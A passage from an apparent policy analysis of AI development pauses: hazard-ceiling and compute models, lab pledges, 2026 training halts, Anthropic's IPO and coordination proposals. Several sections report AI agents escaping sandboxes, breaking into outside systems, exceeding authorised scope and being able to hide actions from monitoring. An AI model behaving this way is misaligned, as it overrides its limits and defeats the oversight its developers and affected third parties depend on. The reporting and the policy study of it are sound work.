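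Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard h would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and at 2.82 a month the average wait for a catastrophe is about 11 days. To bring the final model under the ceiling, S has to reach ln 57 ≈ 4.05, or about 5.8 halvings of the hazard.

If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, it uses 20 times the usual share, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. The climb takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months. If safety research is only *a* times as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum becomes 17.2/*a* months. When *a* is below 0.57, this exceeds 30 months, and no lab can keep both promises, whatever order it works in.

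Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a lab that puts all its compute into safety research never advances. The lowest productivity at which Gan can construct a policy that keeps both promises is 0.69. Whether such a policy exists for productivities between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

The two thresholds don't depend on his assumption that full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He sets the ceiling so that a lab that slows down only when it must will use exactly 12 months, so assuming a 10 percent chance instead gives a much lower ceiling but the same thresholds. If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59.

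### A number nobody has measured

Gan derives his value for the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's guess that a cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but not how much a finding lowers the chance of losing control of a system that does not exist yet. Amodei has argued that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones, but that does not give a regulator a number to use. Some findings may also stop working on stronger models. If half of the knowledge is lost as models get stronger, Gan's policy needs safety research to be slightly more productive than he assumes.

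The regulator cannot wait for better evidence, because much of it would come from work on stronger models during the climb. At full speed the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13, less than five months before the end. Promising to set the ceiling later would also bring back the commitment problem, since every lab would then have a reason to argue that the evidence requires a looser one. So the regulator has to choose a rule that works at the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

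The table shows what happens if safety research goes worse than expected and the lab stays within the ceiling by slowing down whenever the hazard reaches it.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance of catastrophe under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 75 percent | 64.5 percent |
| Half | 33 months | 93.5 percent | 88 percent |
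| A quarter | 76 months | 97.9 percent | 98.6 percent |

In the last row, the lab waits more than six years and ends up slightly worse off than at full speed, because a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few. A government seems unlikely to keep the ceiling in place for that long, and a lab that expects the government to give way has little reason to prepare for the ceiling.

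### What compute growth does during a pause

A lab's compute keeps growing while it waits. If it doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late has four times as much at every stage of its research programme, which is why it can follow the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. In Gan's notation, with K for compute, G for its growth rate, x for the share in capability research and τ for the delay,

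x·e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x · K(u)

at every stage u of the programme.

This fact supports both sides of a dispute over whether a pause merely defers progress to a later jump. If the lab resumes with half of its compute in research, as before, it has four times the research compute it would have had. Gan assumes that speed rises with the square root of research compute, so the lab at first moves twice as fast. A 12-month pause at the start of the climb then delays the finish by only 5.2 months, and the second half of the capability gain takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The formula leaves out better methods discovered during the pause, which would make the jump larger.

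The lab could instead keep to the original path and put the spare 37.5 percent of its compute into safety. Even a lab that jumps may run less risk overall, because dangerous models exist for fewer months. Gan tests this in an extreme case, where safety research achieves nothing and full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A year's pause at the start lowers that risk by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points, because the lab waits with a model that is already dangerous. A pause that begins in month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged.

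That result depends on his assumption that a step in capability is equally dangerous however fast the lab takes it. If haste makes each step more dangerous, as Gan acknowledges it might, the catch-up can add risk. A faster catch-up also leaves outsiders less time to notice a problem and act. The worry about a stored-up jump therefore seems justified if a rule only lifts the pause. The rule can prevent most of the jump by limiting research after the restart to the compute that the original programme would have used at each stage.

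The labs' chip orders also affect the size of the jump. If compute doubles only once a year, a lab that starts a year late needs a quarter of its compute to follow the original path. If compute stops growing, the lab needs half, and it ends the pause with no extra chips for either a larger jump or safety work.

### Learning first

Gan's policy for keeping both promises relies on this growth. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capabilities. It then follows the original programme a year late, with 12.5 percent of its compute in capability research and the rest in safety, and finishes in month 30. If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. The chance falls to 2 percent if safety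 research is as productive as Gan assumes.

Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes after month 30. But a lab that owes one supplier about $3 billion a month, as Anthropic expects to, could not survive those months unless a government paid its bills. The policy is better read as proof that both promises are compatible than as something to write into law.

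Better evidence would greatly reduce customers' losses. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the lab needs to learn for only 7.5 months. It can then give 39 percent of its compute to customers, 40 percent to safety and 21 percent to capability research. Customers lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, but still lose about half in the first two, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

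A more familiar kind of pause fails the test. In this version, the lab stops capability research, moves the half of its compute used for that research into safety, and keeps serving customers. Afterwards it returns to the original programme, with the usual 5 percent for safety. To stay under the ceiling until the end, the pause would have to last 17.2 months (the match with the earlier 17.2 is a coincidence). If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research but half of the knowledge is lost over the climb, a pause that began at once would have to last 35.5 months. The deadline allows only 12 months, so no single pause of this kind works at the scenario's own ceiling, whenever it starts. The lab would also have to keep doing far more safety research after the pause.

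At looser ceilings, the starting date matters. In the version with tripled productivity and lost knowledge, a 12-month pause can satisfy a ceiling of 0.15 a month only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause begins earlier, the lab learns too little to protect the final models, and if it begins later, the lab has already broken the ceiling.

Gan also finds that, judged by total risk alone, the best length for such a pause is either zero or the full time allowed. Each month of waiting exposes people to the current model and adds knowledge that protects them from later ones. If early knowledge keeps its value, then as knowledge accumulates, the risk added by a further month and the risk it removes shrink at the same rate, so a pause worth starting is also worth extending. In Gan's analysis, such a pause ends because a rival is getting close, even though more safety research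 would still be worthwhile.

### Who gives up the compute

The learn-first policy takes compute from customers and capability research at once. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan works out which of the two should give up compute for extra safety research. He allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18-month climb.

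If customers bear the whole loss from extra safety work, capability isn't delayed. A constant rule can then raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The same total loss to customers reduces the risk more if it comes early. If a lab gives safety about 26 percent until it has covered 30 percent of the gain in capability, which takes roughly the first 12 months, and then returns to 5 percent, the risk falls to 52 percent. Customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and compute is scarcer, and knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. A more finely graded schedule lowers the risk by only about one more percentage point.

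Taking a unit of compute from capability research lowers the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because the delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also postpones the point where capability stops rising and the lab could give its research compute to customers. The choice therefore depends on how much compute customers could use by then. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total, taking compute from them now loses less service overall than slowing research does. Otherwise, slowing research loses less. Once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent of services, slowing research is the way to free more compute for safety with less loss of service in either case.

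The same holds if research takes more than 64 percent of a lab's compute to begin with, because each percentage point then accounts for little time. Anthropic may well be above that level, since paying customers account for at most 27 percent of its compute spending. The rest, however, includes free users and internal use.

A regulator that knows little about safety research loses far less by fixing shares than by promising a ceiling. Gan has the regulator choose fixed shares before it learns which of 13 versions of the technology is true. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capabilities, the chosen shares came within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice it could have made with that knowledge. Where safety work does advance capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent sacrifice, even assuming that customers can use all the compute that research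 eventually frees. So a regulator that fixes shares mainly needs to know how much safety research advances capabilities, while one that promises a ceiling needs to know how productive that research is. Fixed shares are a much weaker promise, however, because they leave more than half of the original risk.

### Limits that are too loose

The ceiling that proved too strict to guarantee is also surprisingly loose. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months allows a total chance of catastrophe of

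1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) ≈ 77 percent,

which is more than the 75 percent at full speed. A lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling does a little better, at 64.5 percent. Yet the 12-month pause that fails the monthly test cuts the chance to 15 percent if it comes at the start, for the same year of delay.

The difference comes from when the labs do the extra safety research. The lab that waits for the ceiling to bind works as usual for 13 months and adds safety compute only near the end, while the lab that pauses at once builds knowledge that protects every later model. A monthly ceiling doesn't account for how long a hazard lasts or for the protection a lab is building for later. Gan suggests a budget for cumulative hazard instead. For example, a budget of 0.16 for the whole climb would hold the total chance to about 15 percent. Assessors would still have to estimate the same hazard,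 and the budget would have to fit within the same deadline.

Some loose rules lower safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer brings safety to level β₀ at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)², and the two share revenue of β₁.

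Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875. If a regulator makes the specialist alone responsible for reaching 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly placed rule can lower safety by almost a quarter.

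Floors on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do so until the rule required it.

In the model, the floor backfires only if it binds the specialist alone, it lies just below the level the firms would reach on their own, and both firms share the revenue. Laufer and colleagues also assume that customers pay more for a safer product, and they leave out rival developers and catastrophes. For frontier AI, the result is a reason to be careful with rules that apply only to the companies that build on a lab's models. It does not show that a weak limit on the lab itself would backfire, and in one of the numerical examples, a floor on the developer alone raised safety slightly.

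### Ending the limit

A limit can end on a fixed date, when labs pass a safety test, or when an adjudicator decides to lift it. Labs will use the wait differently in each case.

A fixed end date leaves little to argue about, but labs can plan around it. The earlier single-firm example used a discount rate of 10 percent and a yearly loss of 30 percent. At those rates, a research chip that arrives at the start of a 12-month pause loses a third of its value if it sits idle throughout, or 13 percent if it can serve customers at 60 percent of its research earnings. A chip that arrives on the last day loses nothing. Labs would therefore schedule deliveries for the restart and have data and designs for new training runs ready by then. A fixed date also gives them no extra reason to do safety research, because they resume on the same day whatever they have learned.

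Yet a pause with a fixed end date works better than a compute ceiling when safety research is less productive than expected. Gan compares the rules with safety research at a quarter of its assumed productivity, rescaling the hazards so that development at full speed still carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety lowers that risk by about 20 percentage points, while the ceiling raises it by about 20 and takes 52 months.

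A safety test lets a lab resume sooner if it makes faster progress on safety, which is the incentive a regulator wants. But nobody knows how long the wait will be. If the test requires enough knowledge to bring the final model under Gan's ceiling, a lab that devotes all its compute to safety needs at least 17 months at the assumed productivity, 34 at half that productivity and 69 at a quarter. A lab that thinks it can't pass may gain more from lobbying to weaken the test than from trying to pass it.

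Incentives also depend on whether labs resume separately or together. If each lab may resume as soon as it passes, the first gains a head start, so labs will race to do safety research but will keep their findings to themselves and train their models for the test. If all labs must wait for the slowest, they have reason to share findings, but a lab that has fallen behind may prefer to fail, keeping the others waiting while it catches up in other ways.

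An adjudicator can consider evidence that the drafters did not foresee, including news about a rival. The decision still depends on how productive safety research is, so two honest assessors whose estimates of it differ by a factor of two could recommend dates 17 months apart. The labs will hold most of the evidence, and while they wait, they will put effort into persuading the adjudicator and keep their largest training runs ready to start at short notice.

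Labs' cooperation will depend on what happens if the adjudicator reaches no decision. If the pause then lapses, a lab gains by withholding data and dragging out the process, whereas if the pause continues, the lab gains by handing the data over. A pause that continues by default therefore works better, at least until some final date.

A drafter can combine the three by setting a test that an outside body applies, a final date, and a limit on research compute after the restart. If safety research is not productive enough for the labs to pass by the final date, the government will have to relax either the ceiling or the deadline, and the rule should specify in advance which one. Otherwise the government will have to choose then, under pressure from labs that have waited a year and now have four times the compute.

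## Pauses and pledges that labs impose on themselves

A lab can adopt a limit without waiting for a government, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026. Each lab decided what to stop, for how long, and what evidence would justify restarting, and each was free to reverse those decisions. Anthropic's pledge to pause, the best-known promise of this kind, lasted about two and a half years.

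### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework in which a lab committed to stronger safeguards for stronger models. The company pledged to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to halt both training and release if the matching safeguards weren't ready.

The policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, so that the next rules would exist before anyone needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts what happened to that promise. In October 2024 the company changed how the levels worked. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological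 weapons. The policy then in force gave broad capability thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". The company's main list of changes omitted the removal, which appeared only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge to pause with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

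Anthropic bases its case on what rivals would do. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, quotes the company's June statement that without global coordination, companies must decide about safety "under competitive and geopolitical pressures". The argument has some force, but in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk somewhat, though it bears nearly all the commercial cost.

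In 2025, Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can go back on it without public scrutiny. The pledge did get scrutiny in February 2026, but that did not save it. The Internet Governance Project objects to Anthropic's position for a different reason. It thinks people already know what a coordinated pause would require, and that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to one. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report on version 3.0 *The end of voluntary pauses*. The headline was premature, since both labs paused work several times in the following ten months.

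The condition about a lead has some justification, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model a leader that faces a severe enough hazard does best to wait for its rival. But the condition is least useful when the race is close. If two labs are level and both have such a clause, neither has to stop, even if both would rather stop together. A lab that is six months ahead and regards two months as a significant lead can pause for at most four months while its rival keeps going, and it has to guess how far ahead it is.

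Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example fits this history quite well. Anthropic had little to lose from the pledge in 2023, when its models were far weaker, and the company withdrew it as it came to have more to lose from stopping.

### The pauses of 2026

In the longest delay of the year, Anthropic held back the release of its Mythos model from February to June because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a software developer's sceptical blog. Holding a model back from customers does not by itself stop a lab from using it for research.

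#### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's August halt came after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. By 7 August, OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's safety framework classes as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Some research resumed under new controls, and a significant number of jobs waited for more secure systems.

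OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September. The new safeguards included ongoing monitoring, which added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covered.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and internal use of all its frontier models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, probably a typo for 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

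During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted frontier training with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, whose maintainers have since published a record of it. Outsiders can therefore confirm part of the security work, but not that training stopped.

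Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They reported on 22 October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

According to Reuters, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision kept the model from customers but does not show that OpenAI stopped researching it.

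#### Anthropic's halts

Four Anthropic models also escaped their test environment and got into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error during security tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports this, citing the company's prospectus. Anthropic then suspended some security evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. The pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

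On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, SecurityWeek, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The run had not begun, though some headlines called the delay a halt. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model before starting. He said the company will wait longer if the work falls short by January.

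UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the pause, which he admits will make up some of the lost time. Growing compute could make up more. If compute doubles every six months, a run that starts six weeks late has 17 percent more compute, so a 90-day run could finish in 77 days.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also delayed full internal use of one advanced model for further testing and monitoring.

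As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to make later models more capable. This is a very mild version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. If the research speedup from AI doubles every three months, a lab that waits two weeks still gets 90 percent of the speedup it would have had without waiting.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | What outsiders could check |
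|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | Its own view that the model was too dangerous for the public | General release | Sale of other models | February to June | That the public could not use it |
| OpenAI: August halt | Hugging Face break-in; signs of critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, evaluations, some research | Two weeks | Only OpenAI's account |
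| OpenAI: largest run | The same | The run | The same; Astra's release began on 3 September | Until 28 August | Only OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI: September halt | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days, to 1 October | The software flaws it disclosed |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | The October release | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | No end date given | That the model was not on sale |
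| Anthropic: training environments | Four models entered outside systems | Higher-risk environments and some security evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | A description in the prospectus |
| Anthropic: next model | No incident, by its account | The start of pretraining | Smaller research; new models on 9 November | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | The delay is in the prospectus, the dates are not public |

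### What the pauses have in common

Most of these pauses followed an escape or a bad test result. In a post about a model built for long tasks, OpenAI gives a reason to expect more pauses. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while the new one often kept looking for a way out.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two halts add up to 25 days, while Gan's safety policies need 12 months. The halts allowed time to repair research systems, which is valuable but serves a different purpose from giving safety research a lead over capability.

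A lab whose agents are breaking into other companies' computers also has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. The halts are therefore weak evidence of what the same lab would do if stopping were expensive and the danger fell mostly on others. OpenAI says its August halt fulfilled its promise to respond to "unacceptable" risk with measures that include slowing or stopping, but the company decides what is unacceptable. Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are better tests of self-restraint, because holding them back meant giving up sales.

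News about the halts also came late. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, a developer benefits from stopping because its rival learns of it and stops too. OpenAI described its two-week halt in the past tense when it announced it on 18 August. It ended its autumn halt on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. A rival that had stopped in response and waited for that news would have stayed stopped 22 days longer than OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into the autumn halt. It must have prepared the release earlier, but the halt gave it no reason to wait.

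The closest thing to a binding rule is a small one in OpenAI's monitoring system. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The activity therefore stops by default, and anyone who wants to continue has to produce evidence. None of the larger pauses had such a published default. Even this rule depends on the monitoring, in which METR and Redwood found a gap.

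### Costly signal or convenient timing

Supporters can read a pause as proof that a lab means what it says. That works only if a lab that cared less about safety would not have done the same. Suppose being believed is worth b to either kind of lab. The pause costs an indifferent lab c and a sincere lab a smaller amount c′, because the sincere lab values the safety work. The pause tells them apart when

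c′ < b < c.

If b is larger than c, both kinds of lab pause and outsiders learn nothing.

Anthropic's delay is a hard case because the company was selling its shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, priced the shares on 18 November and listed them on Nasdaq the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*, drawing on AFP, reports that the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, about $79.4 billion of which went to the company. The larger figure of $107 billion includes another $26 billion from private placements, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the first day's close of $97.17, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion with options and the like, according to The Paypers'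 *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which cites Reuters. The often-quoted $2 trillion is based on the price early that day.

The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 1 percent gain was worth $15 billion to shareholders. A low estimate of the delay's cost counts only postponed sales. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised that by a fifth, the delay postponed $1.6 billion of revenue, about 0.1 percent of the company's value. Even a slight preference among investors for responsible management could offset that.

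A high estimate of about $50 billion includes the lab's lost ground in the race. In Gan's calibration, a lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 percent when it drops six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals, and the prize is about half of what the lab is worth. The estimate probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and OpenAI had lost time as well. Since the cost could be anywhere from $2 billion to $50 billion, nobody outside the company can tell whether the delay was a serious sacrifice or cheap publicity.

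The argument that the delay was conveniently timed comes mainly from Tech Trenches. The prospectus had already said that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month", and had listed the delay as a risk to investors. Five weeks later, after the shares had been sold, the same delay became the subject of an essay and worldwide headlines. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. METR's evaluators had been working inside the company, but their stay ended on 29 October, before the run was due to begin. The products that would bring in money that quarter still came out on schedule.

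The sequence also counts against the theory that Anthropic used the delay to sell shares. Buyers first learned of the delay from a document that described it as a possible loss of revenue and of ground to competitors, and false statements in that document carry legal risk. The blog acknowledges that this makes it likely that something really was delayed. The essay came 12 days after the company had fixed the offer price. A higher share price could still have brought in money, since the banks could buy up to 147 million more shares, worth about $12 billion, but that is a small part of the offering.

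The blog also argues that Anthropic's warnings this year have always come near a product launch or a financing event. This is weak evidence, because such events were frequent. Between Amodei's first essay on 12 September and his second on 30 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released two more models and listed its shares. Of those 80 days, 69 fell within 11 days of one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would very probably have looked well timed.

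According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, it would slow down only along with the industry, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to have AI improve AI. The delay went slightly further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. The transfer of more than 100 staff may be better evidence than the date, since it is harder to reverse and other people can notice it. A delay that ran well past January would be stronger evidence than either.

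### What could hold a lab to its word

Anthropic's governance is unusual for a listed company. Its seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

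This protects a pause from impatient investors but not from the founders, who can end a pause as freely as they began it and whose shares were worth almost $150 billion at the offer price. The company also remains bound by its long compute contracts. The listing does make a longer pause more affordable. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before the listing, by thezvi's count.

Anthropic's trust looks like the best candidate to enforce a pledge, because its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to replace directors and wait for them to act, which is slow when the pause lasts six weeks. thezvi adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and thinks the trust serves good corporate governance more than AI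 safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to the filing cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic could make the trust much more useful by writing into its charter that a paused run may restart only with the trustees' consent.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this duty may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Directors who pause therefore have a good defence if shareholders complain. But the duty does not force them to pause, because they can balance the same interests and decide to continue. Under Delaware law, only shareholders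 can sue over that balance, which excludes nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm.

Disclosure rules can punish a lab for misleading investors about a pause, but not for openly ending it early. If Anthropic told investors that a run would start in January and secretly started it in November, it could face lawsuits and regulatory action. If it instead announced in December that its safeguards were now good enough and started the run then, it would have misled nobody. Even a secret early start might go unpunished, because investors usually sue over losses and an early start could well raise the share price. A disclosure duty would work better with a more specific promise, for example that no run above a stated size will begin before a stated test, with the result published in the next quarterly report. Anthropic would then have to keep the promise, break it openly or risk legal action by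 hiding the breach.

Employees are the most likely to know whether a training run has started, and they can punish a broken promise by leaving. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei describing similar pressure in recruiting. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. The threat of leaving is credible only if many employees would go, and most of the pressure so far has come from individuals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, but neither lab stopped work in response.

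The listing made thousands of employees millionaires on paper, so they can afford to resign, but it also tied their wealth to a share price that a long pause might lower. The founders would need the support of these same employees to overrule the trust.

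## Agreements between labs

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and lowers the shared risk only a little. If all the labs slowed down together, none would have to fall behind. Researchers, employees and chief executives have proposed versions of this since 2023, but no two frontier developers have publicly agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. One obstacle is distrust, and another is that such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

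### From an open letter to a request for tools

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be verifiable and include every key developer, but didn't explain how to verify it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the idea "made little sense" then because it was unclear what labs would do with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He may be right about alignment research, but labs and governments could have spent those six months on ways to verify a pause, which they still lacked in 2026.

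Six months after the letter, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, and pause when a model fails. The developer would stop training that model and others like it, hold back their release, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. The developer or a third party would notify the other labs, which would do the same with their own similar models. All of them would resume only after studying the problem, adding safeguards, and meeting set safety thresholds.

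The scheme doesn't specify how bad a result has to be to count as a failure, or which models count as similar. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but those experts could still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

Who gains from a pause also depends on how a "similar model" is defined. The leader's model will usually fail a test first, and a rival whose best model is a year behind may have nothing similar to stop, so it can keep training until it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader facing enough danger lets the follower catch up and then advances with it. In practice, a leader might prefer to run an easier test to avoid having to pause.

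*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed since July, asks for much less. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but they signed as individuals and promised nothing on behalf of their companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of them, says in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but want to have the option later.

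The signatories' published comments show little agreement beyond the statement itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and thinks survival depends on slowing it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved, whereas Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence thinks pacing works only if it is international. The statement is good evidence that people inside the labs want a way to slow development, but it provides very little evidence of when they would use it.

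### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and asked labs to slow down now. He wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training. His three steps are:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
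3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step is the agreement between labs. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, it could set checkpoints at which a model that showed a certain capability would need certain alignment certifications before its developer continued. It could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

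Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. If so, an agreement that first needs a change in the law may come too late to prevent it.

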